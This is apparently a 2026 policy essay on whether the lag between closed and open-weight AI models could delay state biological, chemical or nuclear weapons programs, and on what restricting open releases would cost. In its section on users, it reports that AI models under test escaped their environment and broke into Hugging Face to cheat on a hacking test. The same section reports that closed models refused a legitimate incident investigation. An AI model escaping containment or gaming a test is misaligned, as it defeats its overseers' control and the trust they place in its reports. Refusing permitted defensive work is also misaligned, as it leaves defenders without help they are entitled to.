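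Honest reporting might have mattered more. In the autumn of 1990, Kamel falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons. A model could have produced a realistic schedule from accurate progress reports, but the people who wrote the reports had reasons to hide the delays, and a model given the same reports would probably have repeated their errors.

The most useful advice to Saddam would have been to postpone the invasion of Kuwait, because he could wait for the bomb until the invasion created a deadline. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded, and the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) similarly expected a small arsenal by then. The chapter *Iraq versus the United States* finds the timing of the invasion particularly puzzling because the nuclear program was progressing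 rapidly.

Suppose a useful closed AI model had appeared on the day of the order, with an open-weight equivalent six months later. The open version would have arrived in mid-February 1991, a month after the bombing started. The lag would have kept the model from the crash program entirely, but it probably wouldn't have changed the result, because the program was too far from finishing for even the closed model to save it. A lag can be decisive only if a program would finish in time with the better model but not without it.

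### Where states get their models

The lag between open and closed models applies directly only to states that depend on public releases. A state with its own AI developers may have better models than those released publicly.

The United States is the only country that consistently has frontier developers. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, although its data also credits Google DeepMind's models to Britain. A government with frontier developers in its country could arrange to use a model before the public can, so the lag for its own programs may be zero or negative.

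Having a domestic developer doesn't help a state if the developer's models are worse than those anybody can download. The French company Mistral released a closed model, Mistral Medium 3, in May 2025. It scores 135 on Epoch's index, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released four months earlier, scores 139.

China is the main example of a country that is usually behind the frontier but has strong domestic suppliers. Epoch estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It measures the lag each day as the time since the leading American model was no better than the current best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model overtook GPT-4, which had come out in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's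 o3, released that April.

Seven months is more than double the three-month lag that Epoch found for open-weight models over almost the same period. The open-weight lag is shorter partly because that estimate uses the lenient 5% rule. It is also shorter because some of the best open-weight models in the earlier years were American, so the best open model was sometimes ahead of the best Chinese one.

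Estimates of the gap in 2026 vary widely. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap between the US and China as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7% in March. A percentage lead that small can still take months to close.

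China's best model is at least as good as its best open-weight one, so the open-weight results limit how far behind China can be. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was two to five months behind in late 2026, depending on the test. So the American lead by then was probably shorter than Epoch's seven-month average, at least on public tests.

China's government may also have models that other states can't download. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that in spring 2026 Alibaba and Z.ai released new models only as paid services, as Tencent and Baidu already did with their leading models. The companies need revenue because they have far less investment than their American competitors. ByteDance has always kept its models closed, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, the highest-rated Chinese model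 on one index at release (*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*), and those of Qwen4-Max in November (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

If the best Chinese models are closed, Chinese institutions face a shorter lag than states that rely on downloads. This advantage was probably small in late 2026, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was close to the frontier and anyone could download it. It could grow if more Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights. A state might then benefit from having a friendly government as a supplier. China, for example, could give a partner access to a closed model, and outsiders might never find out.

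Most other countries depend on what developers release. Chinese open-weight models have spread around the world and become "unavoidable", according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. North Korea and Iran probably depend on these releases, and Russia may too, but little public evidence shows which models, if any, their weapons scientists use.

### Distillation, theft and hosted models

A state can sometimes benefit from a closed model before an open equivalent appears. The best-documented route is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, and describes increasingly sophisticated distillation of American models. It suggests that distillation could weaken American restrictions on selling advanced chips to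 China.

How much time distillation saves is disputed. One U.S. official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account is conclusive, because American officials have an interest in blaming distillation and Chinese developers in playing it down.

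The measured lag of four to seven months already includes whatever help distillation gave, because evaluators test a model as it is, however its developer trained it. Subtracting more months for distillation would therefore be a mistake. Public estimates of the lag don't cover private models, though, and Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for defense, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The documents show military interest in distillation, but not that it has produced anything better than the best open-weight models, and the work they describe isn't necessarily related to biological or chemical weapons.

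A state that stole a closed model's weights would have no lag for that model, and it would be ahead of the public if the developer had not yet released it. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, since neither the thief nor the company would want to disclose a theft.

Foreign users also reach closed models through the companies that host them. OpenAI does not serve Chinese users directly, but as late as 2024 Microsoft said its business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic estimated that cutting off Chinese users had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, which suggests they had used its models heavily. A weapons program with access to closed models might face no lag for ordinary programming or engineering. On sensitive questions it would face refusals and leave records with a foreign company,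 so the lag there would stay closer to the measured one.

### Which states the lag can delay

| Source of models | Example | Lag the state faces | When the lag could delay a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers at home | United States | None, or less than none with early access | Hardly ever |
| Capable suppliers at home or in an allied country | China | The distance between its best supplier and the frontier, about seven months on average in 2023–2025 | When the program needs something its own suppliers can't yet provide |
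| Public releases | Probably North Korea and Iran | The open-weight lag, about four to seven months | When the program needs a new model and has no other access to one |

The lag between open and closed models is most likely to delay the states in the last row. Even they would be delayed only if the newest model could speed up work on the critical path. If the U.S. State Department is right about North Korea's existing program, late access to a model might delay an improved weapon there, but not a first one.

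Months could matter more to Iran, because its leaders might order a switch from legitimate research to weapons during a crisis. Iran would then have a deadline, as Iraq did in 1990, and a delay of a few months could prevent it from having a weapon in time.

A deadline makes each month more valuable, but a government in a hurry is also likely to choose methods its people already know, for which it least needs the latest model. Iraq's crash nuclear program used fuel that was already in the country because the new enrichment plants were too far from finished. A rushed biological or chemical program would have similar reasons to choose an older weapon, for which older models and existing staff might provide enough help.

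## What defenders can do with the time

A delay has lasting value only if it leaves defenders better protected than they would have been without it. If they do nothing with it, the danger is just as large when it arrives a few months later. A typical lag is four to seven months, which is longer than companies need to fix most software flaws. But the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine took almost eleven months, and its developers could start only once they knew which virus they were targeting.

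### The preparation window

When AISI argued in July 2026 that the lag gives defenders time to prepare, it was writing about hacking, where defenders can do useful work straight away. It cited advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had already encouraged organizations to invest in basic security and AI-based defenses. An organization that does this within four months keeps the benefit after open-weight models catch up. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has also told organizations to prepare. According to Lawfare, the alliance believes governments can no longer keep powerful AI hacking tools out of hostile hands.

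In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, made a broader argument that also covers biology. It starts from the premise that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

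This makes it feasible to control who can build the very best models, but very hard to keep any fixed level of ability scarce, including the level needed to help with a weapon. Toner compares the problem to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner therefore wants governments to treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which they know what hostile users will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Shortly before that term appeared, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urged societies to try to control the spread of an AI ability and also to reduce the harm they could expect once it had spread.

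Developers can lengthen the buffer by releasing open-weight models later, or forecasters can do so by recognizing a dangerous ability earlier. The second gives defenders more time without restricting anyone. Toner thought the buffer had already begun by 2025 for one ability, helping novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of it.

The slow progress on screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of Toner's examples of a defense, suggests that a longer buffer may not help much by itself. In September 2026, well over a year after Toner wrote, Guerra (2026) was still arguing for mandatory screening in the United States in *Newly created viruses are a warning*. By then defenders had had much longer than a typical lag, and Congress had still not passed a law requiring it.

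Toner's essay is about terrorists rather than states, and she doesn't promise that defenders will succeed. If AI improves very fast, several new threats could arrive at once, and the buffer for each might be too short to use.

### How fast defenses improve

Even in software, a fix still has to be installed after it is written. In late 2021 a security researcher reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that runs inside a huge number of other products. Its maintainers released a fix about two weeks later. But a U.S. government review board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer, because many organizations didn't know they had the program.

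Vaccines take longer at almost every step. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and Moderna had a vaccine design two days later. On December 2, Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to get approval after a large trial. That was 326 days after the sequence came out, and the developers had spent nearly all of them on testing and manufacturing. Supply took longer still, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

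AI is already helping with the design step. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins attached to its target as intended in 2022, and about half did by 2025. This should help small teams develop medicines. But if design takes two days out of 326, even a perfect design tool would save less than 1% of the time, just as faster desk work saves an attacker little.

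The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The G7 governments backed this goal, called the 100 Days Mission, in 2021. Counting from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, a COVID-19 vaccine would have been ready on April 20, 2020, more than seven months earlier than the actual one. Meeting the goal would gain defenders more time than the entire open-weight lag, by most estimates. It is still only a goal, and it depends on years of earlier work on related viruses.

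A secret weapons program won't publish its agent's genetic sequence the way scientists did for COVID-19, and defenders can't start on a vaccine for an agent they don't know about, however long the lag is. During the lag, they can prepare for the agents they already expect, or build defenses that work against many. Toner's examples include a universal flu vaccine, antivirals that work against a wide range of viruses, protective equipment, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Kaelber thinks preparing to stop pandemics of viruses that scientists already understand matters most for now, because current AI tools can help people alter known viruses but can't invent entirely new ones.

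A government can expand a stockpile within about a year if somebody already makes the product. In November 2001 the United States, which had roughly 15 million doses of smallpox vaccine, ordered 155 million more for delivery by the end of 2002. Handing out existing supplies is much faster. Israel had already stockpiled gas masks, and it gave them to most of its population between October 1990 and the start of the Gulf War in January 1991. Against chemical weapons, a government can do little beyond this kind of preparation, because an attack is over long before anyone could develop a new treatment.

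Stockpiles also run down. The United States sent out tens of millions of respirator masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had replaced few of them by the time COVID-19 arrived. If a government buys supplies and then neglects them, it loses what it gained from the extra months.

Disease surveillance can expand at a similar speed. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up a national system for finding COVID-19 in sewage in September 2020, and by February 2022 it had more than 400 testing sites. An unknown pathogen is harder to find than one whose genetic sequence is public. Harvard's Belfer Center calls current outbreak detection "too reactive". *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recommends a nationwide monitoring system that would use genetic sequencing to pick up any pathogen, with legal standards for coverage and speed.

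Companies that sell made-to-order DNA check the customer and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. They can update their screening software quickly. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes researchers who found a weakness in current screening tools and then patched it. The law has changed much more slowly. President Biden ordered a screening framework in October 2023, and officials published it in April 2024. It covered purchases made with federal research money but not purely private ones. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. In June 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening, according to Guerra, but the federal legislation was still a proposal that September.

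| Defense | How long it has taken | Could it change in 4 to 12 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | About two weeks for Log4j, years to install everywhere | Yes, in well-run organizations |
| Handing out existing masks | About three months in Israel, 1990–91 | Yes, if the stock exists |
| Updating DNA-screening software | Quick once somebody finds the weakness | Yes |
| Making DNA screening compulsory | Almost three years of U.S. efforts by September 2026 | Yes in principle, but not on past form |
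| Monitoring sewage for a known disease | 17 months to reach over 400 U.S. sites | Partly |
| Buying more of an existing vaccine | About 13 months allowed for the 2001 smallpox order | Partly |
| Developing a new vaccine | 326 days for COVID-19 | Only just, and only for a known pathogen |

The defenses that can change fastest are mostly decisions, software and existing supplies. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, worry that attackers have an advantage because AI tools may keep improving at the pace of computing while the physical infrastructure for biological defense does not. This worry applies more to small groups than to states, because a state program also has plenty of slow physical work to do.

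### What a year of warning was worth in Iran

Governments have made concessions before to gain months. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. American negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated it at two or three months before the deal, and the deal was meant to keep it at a year or more for at least ten years. Turning the uranium into a working bomb would have taken longer.

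Iran's one-year breakout time was valuable because inspectors could detect a rush to make bomb material and governments could then respond. Inspectors had continuous access to Iran's declared enrichment plants, so they would probably have noticed a rush there within days or weeks. That left most of the year for negotiation, new sanctions or, as a last resort, bombing the plants. If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, Iran could contest their access for up to 24 days. A 24-day dispute would have used up about 40% of a two-month breakout time, but only about 7% of a year.

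As long as Iran kept to the limits, it also stayed a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. But that protection depended on the deal. The United States withdrew in May 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits the following year, and by February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

A model lag starts when a company releases a closed model, whereas Iran's clock would have started when Iran did something that inspectors could see. The lag ends on the same date whatever any weapons program is doing. When the open-weight version appears, the program can download it along with thousands of other users, and nobody can tell which download is the program's. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* similarly concludes that nuclear inspection methods are no longer enough once powerful models run on local hardware.

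Inspectors also have much less to examine with AI models than with nuclear programs, because copying a file leaves no missing material to count. Even with enriched uranium to track, nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

A suspicious request to a closed model is the nearest thing to a trigger. According to Kaelber, Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid what country they were in while asking its Claude models for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Hiding a location doesn't prove that a user works for a government, but a company can investigate the account and pass on a warning. The lag preserves this source of warning for the newest abilities, though a patient state can avoid detection by waiting for an open-weight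 model that has them.

Governments could also agree in advance to release money for surveillance or stockpiles if a company's tests show that a new closed model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers of this general kind, so that action comes before a crisis. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a trust fund for early warning that would release emergency money automatically. A trigger tied to model tests would start the defenders' work promptly, but it wouldn't reveal which state, if any, had begun to build a weapon.

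### A simple account of the value

The benefit of a lag against one state's program can be written as

**B = p × D × (h + g).**

Here p is the chance that the lag delays the program at all, and D is the delay in months if it does. The other two terms measure the value of each month of delay. The expected harm for each month that the state holds the weapon is h, and the lasting reduction in harm from one more month of preparation is g.

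The table uses D = 3.7 months from the earlier worked example and gives B in multiples of h. A value of 2 means the lag prevents as much expected harm as two months without the weapon.

| Chance that the lag binds | Preparation adds nothing (g = 0) | Preparation worth as much as delay (g = h) | Preparation worth five times as much (g = 5h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
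| 50% | 1.9 | 3.7 | 11.1 |

The benefit is proportional to p, so an analyst who thinks the lag has a 50% chance of binding will value it ten times as highly as one who thinks the chance is 5%. The effect of increasing g depends on its size relative to h. If g is a tenth of h, doubling it raises the benefit by about 9%. If g is five times h, doubling it raises the benefit by 83%.

No source gives firm values for p, h or g. The value of p is probably low for a government with no deadline, but it could rise suddenly. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials and experts, built around an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and starts a pandemic. In the scenario, several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons, and such a race would give many programs a deadline at once.

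The second term, h, combines the chance that a state uses its weapon in a given month with the damage it would do. It should also include accidents, such as the 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. For a state that already has such weapons, as the U.S. State Department says North Korea and Russia do, h covers only the extra harm from an improved weapon, which could be much smaller.

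The hardest term to judge is g, because it depends on whether defenders would eventually have done the same work without the lag. Suppose one extra month of preparation permanently reduces the danger by 1%, and the state would keep its weapon for 30 years, or 360 months. Then g is 1% of 360 months of harm, or 3.6 times h, so the preparation is worth much more than the delay itself. This assumes defenders would never make up the lost month. If they would have filled the same stockpile by the same date either way, g is zero, and the only gain is the time without the weapon, which h already counts.

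A month of preparation is therefore most valuable when defenders can't catch up later. This could happen if the state plans to attack as soon as the weapon is ready, or if visible defenses would persuade its leaders to cancel the project before it is finished. It could also happen if the lag prompts a government to do something it would otherwise never do.

The formula leaves out other attackers, natural outbreaks, and benefits that don't depend on the lag, such as a vaccine team's early access to a better closed model. A new vaccine factory may be well worth building even if the lag never delays any state.

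### Blocking small groups and deterring states

Small groups are easier to delay than states, so p is likely to be higher for them. If screening stops a small group's order for DNA, its attack may never happen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that frontier developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

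A state can get around such obstacles more easily. Guerra points out that some actors can grow biological material themselves instead of buying synthetic DNA, and that others have enough expertise to manage without AI. Kaelber argues that AI won't let anyone manufacture viruses without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain, but a government can own those parts.

In August 2026, RAND published a report proposing nine layers of defense against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) says the layers aim to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter attacks. Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which would leave some time to build the layers.

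The RAND team sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly funded individual or small group to a state whose AI and biology research is close to America's. ScholarPeer reports that the team found ideologically driven groups fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while state programs are hard to block but easier to deter. A government has territory, an economy and leaders who usually want to stay in power, so other governments can threaten something it values.

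Pooling warning signs is one proposed layer of defense that could help against both. AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies each see scattered signs that mean little alone, and the team thinks combining them could expose a pattern. This would supply part of the trigger that a model lag lacks. But a state that uses downloaded models and its own suppliers would leave far fewer signs.

The RAND report covers only attacks about ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and it concentrates on preventing a release. Attacks with many of the weapons that states have built, including nerve agents and anthrax, would fall far below that threshold. The argument for deterrence probably applies to these weapons too, since others can retaliate against the owner of a battlefield weapon, but the RAND team didn't try to show this. The hardest defenses on the report's list would take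 more than four years to build, at least seven times as long as a typical lag. Several would also be less effective if only the United States adopted them.

Deterrence can work by threatening to punish an attacker or by convincing it that an attack would achieve little. Guerra stresses the second, deterrence by denial, and argues that it works only if governments demonstrate their defenses in public. One way to do that is to respond quickly to natural outbreaks, and Guerra cites CEPI's recent funding of a fast-track vaccine against Ebola in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider both traditional forms increasingly insufficient. They propose "deterrence by resilience", which combines prevention, detection, attribution and recovery to make an adversary doubt that an attack would succeed or spread. In practice this is close to a broader version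 of denial. Both proposals need many of the same laboratories, monitoring systems and stockpiles.

Threatening to punish an attacker works as a deterrent only if defenders can identify who attacked. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it believed was responsible. Britain took only eight days to publicly blame Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, partly because it could identify an unusual agent that Russia had developed. A biological attack could be harder to trace than either if it looked like a natural outbreak. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to turn FELIX, a U.S. intelligence research program for finding signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service.

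Deterrence may have worked against Iraq in 1991. Although Saddam Hussein had authorized biological attacks, Iraqi forces didn't fire their biological or chemical weapons at the coalition. Some Iraqi officials later said they had feared American nuclear retaliation. Iraq may have had other reasons for not attacking, and the threat did not stop it from building the weapons.

Deterrence lowers h if it makes a state less likely to use its weapon, and each month of delay is then worth less. Deterrence is weakest when a government expects to lose power whatever it does. A regime facing defeat in war may have little left for others to threaten, and the same war could set the deadline that makes a few months of delay decisive.

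## What restricting open releases costs and how much lag it preserves

A ban on open releases keeps a model's capabilities from a weapons program only until somebody outside the ban publishes an equally good model. If the United States alone had banned open releases in late 2026, it would have gained nothing against a foreign program, because the leading open-weight models were Chinese and the program could have kept downloading them. The ban would still have hurt American developers who publish weights and the people who rely on their models.

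### Who else is publishing

A permanent ban on open releases increases the lag by the number of months that the best supplier outside the ban trails the best supplier before the ban. A rule that only delays releases increases the lag by the length of the delay or by that same number of months, whichever is smaller.

The table gives a rough estimate based on Raschka's release-day lags for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. It assumes developers in other countries are a year behind, which is a guess. Its last column uses the earlier example of a 24-month research stage in which AI's help doubles the pace of work every year.

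| Who stops publishing | Best remaining source | Lag at release | Added lag | Extra delay to the research stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Chinese developers | 64 days | None | None |
| American developers | Chinese developers | 64 days | None | None |
| Chinese developers | American developers | 175 days | 111 days | 2.3 months |
| Both | Developers elsewhere | 1 year (assumed) | 301 days | 6.7 months |

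China could therefore add more lag by acting alone than the United States could, although a joint ban could add the most. The estimates for a Chinese or joint ban could easily be wrong by months, because the two models came out at different times and American companies might respond to a Chinese withdrawal by releasing a better model than Ergo.

A U.S. rule would have had more effect in July 2024, when the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But that December, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that matched or beat Llama on most tests, so blocking Meta's release would have delayed public access to that level of ability by about five months at most.

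Washington could target Chinese models instead of American ones. According to an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 to ban AI exports to China and AI imports from it, including open-weight models. An import ban would change what American companies run, but it wouldn't affect North Korea, which doesn't download its models through the United States. Sanctions on a Chinese developer might work better, since they could cut it off from American technology and slow its next model. The added lag would depend on how much the developer needed that technology, and outsiders can only guess at that.

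None of these rules would affect models that people have already downloaded. Suppose the United States and China had both stopped open releases on December 3, 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Every weapons program that wanted the model could have kept its copy, and the lag would have grown by one day each day, reaching a year after about nine months. The ban would have added no lag for any task that Kimi K3.1 Pro could already do.

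### What governments have done so far

American policy on open weights changed little between 2024 and mid-2026. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict them yet, because it thought there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act if they grew.

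In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some closed models, but exempted published weights. Just Security links the exemption to the backlash against SB 1047, a California safety bill covering open models, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a few months earlier. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the rule for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is free. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply.

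Two months later the administration published its AI Action Plan, which treats open-weight models as a strategic asset. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish, and asks the government to create a supportive environment for those that do. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that Brussels and Beijing were also promoting open AI, and that the risks "remain largely unaddressed".

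The harshest American intervention was against closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department, worried about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, told Anthropic that it needed a license to export them to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody. The department had lifted the controls by July 9, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank.

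The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, and within about a week White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations, which restrict a company's access to American technology, would be "on the table". China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In September, three U.S. security agencies accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported.

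The sanctions dispute is mostly about intellectual property. The administration favors open-weight models as long as American companies make them, as an article in Just Security points out. A policy that replaced Kimi with an equally good American open-weight model would satisfy the administration, but a foreign weapons program could use the American model just as easily.

### What Beijing's draft would change

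China's draft export controls are the most important policy for the lag because they could reach the companies whose open models determine its length. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

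The published draft is much milder. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Their notice, MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026), exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. It also requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies from that day, giving the recipient, the country and the intended use. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not apply to foreigners who use Chinese models through apps, websites or programming interfaces.

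A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that companies making new open releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licenses, so they could export almost as soon as they filed the paperwork (Xie and Huang, 2026). But the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. It would also add some technology related to disease-causing microbes, under biomedicine rather than AI.

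The draft's numerical thresholds include training that uses more than 10^26 operations, models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and performance among the world's ten best, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. These thresholds measure size and general ability, so they would be a poor way to find the models that matter most for weapons. A smaller model trained on the right biological data could fall below all of them. The draft would also prohibit exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data", whatever their size.

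The registration requirement did not stop open releases in its first weeks. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models by October 22. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. Public consultation closed on November 15, and companies must keep registering until the revised list takes effect.

It is unclear whether Beijing will go further. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, wrote two weeks before the draft that China's most powerful models were unlikely to stay freely downloadable. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as a reminder that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, not as a decision to do so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have been forecasting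 a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and that the open releases have continued.

China has strong reasons to keep releasing open models. The Jamestown Foundation, which studies Chinese policy, describes open weights as a hedge against American restrictions on computing exports. Open weights also win foreign users for companies that might otherwise struggle to gain trust. Z.ai's product director, Zixuan Li, said in 2025 that openness was "necessary" for now to get people to use its models.

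But the Chinese government worries about what those models can do. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought regulation might be imminent as models such as GLM-5.2 closed in on the frontier. If China restricts its best models, the reason will probably be hacking, which threatens its own networks. That could still produce a lag in biology, because a company that withholds a model's weights to prevent hacking also withholds its biology abilities.

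A joint rule with the United States looks further off, because the United States wants more American open-weight models and China proposes to license open releases automatically. The obvious place to discuss one would be the dialogue on advanced AI and the channel for reporting incidents that the two governments set up in September 2026.

### What users would lose

A rule that makes weapons programs wait longer for open models makes everyone else wait just as long. Many legitimate users could use closed models in the meantime, but a weapons program can't easily do that if those models refuse to help it. The delay therefore hurts legitimate users who need the weights themselves the most.

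Restricting open releases can hold back research that requires access to a model's parameters, such as studying how the model works inside or testing new safeguards by training them in. A closed developer can give some outsiders access, but it chooses who gets it and what they may publish. How much a delay matters depends on the research. A team studying how models represent facts can probably use last year's model, but a team checking whether the newest model is dangerous needs access to that model.

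Governments also build on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter Consensus Drift, describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, including 50 language models. Of the 40 model projects that disclose how they were built, 23 used an existing open-weight model, including four that also built from scratch, and the other 17 started from scratch. If new releases were banned, these governments would keep the models they have already adapted, but their projects would gradually fall behind.

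Private hosting matters to anyone with confidential data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with their safeguards off when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open-weight models, to try to cheat on a hacking test. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators needed to show an AI model the real commands the intruders had used, but the leading closed models refused to help because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

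Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The company says it finished in hours what would usually have taken days. None of its sensitive data left its hardware.

This is the best evidence that defenders sometimes need open weights, though it is a single incident reported by a company whose business depends on open weights. Closed developers could also reduce the problem by giving vetted defenders versions that refuse less. Uren mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI already have programs that give security firms access to advanced models. A small hospital probably wouldn't already have that access when it was attacked.

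The equivalent in biology would be a vaccine laboratory whose legitimate questions resemble those of a weapons program. An open-weight model might help it when a closed one refuses to answer. But the laboratory can plan ahead for approved access, so its need is less urgent than that of a company under attack.

### Allies, enforcement and control

Allied governments have a more awkward problem, because the open-weight models they use are mostly Chinese. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted these models uncritically.

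An article in Lawfare compares the situation with China's building of telecom networks in poorer countries. Cheap Chinese equipment brought those countries an essential technology, but Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its own network. A downloaded model gives its owner more independence than a telecom network does, because the supplier can't switch it off, but the owner still depends on getting the next model and on the surrounding chips and software.

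The June directive gave these governments a reason to want their own weights. Customers around the world lost two of Anthropic's best models because of a letter from the U.S. Commerce Department. A country that had built a public service on either model would have needed a replacement immediately, while a model on its own servers would have kept working.

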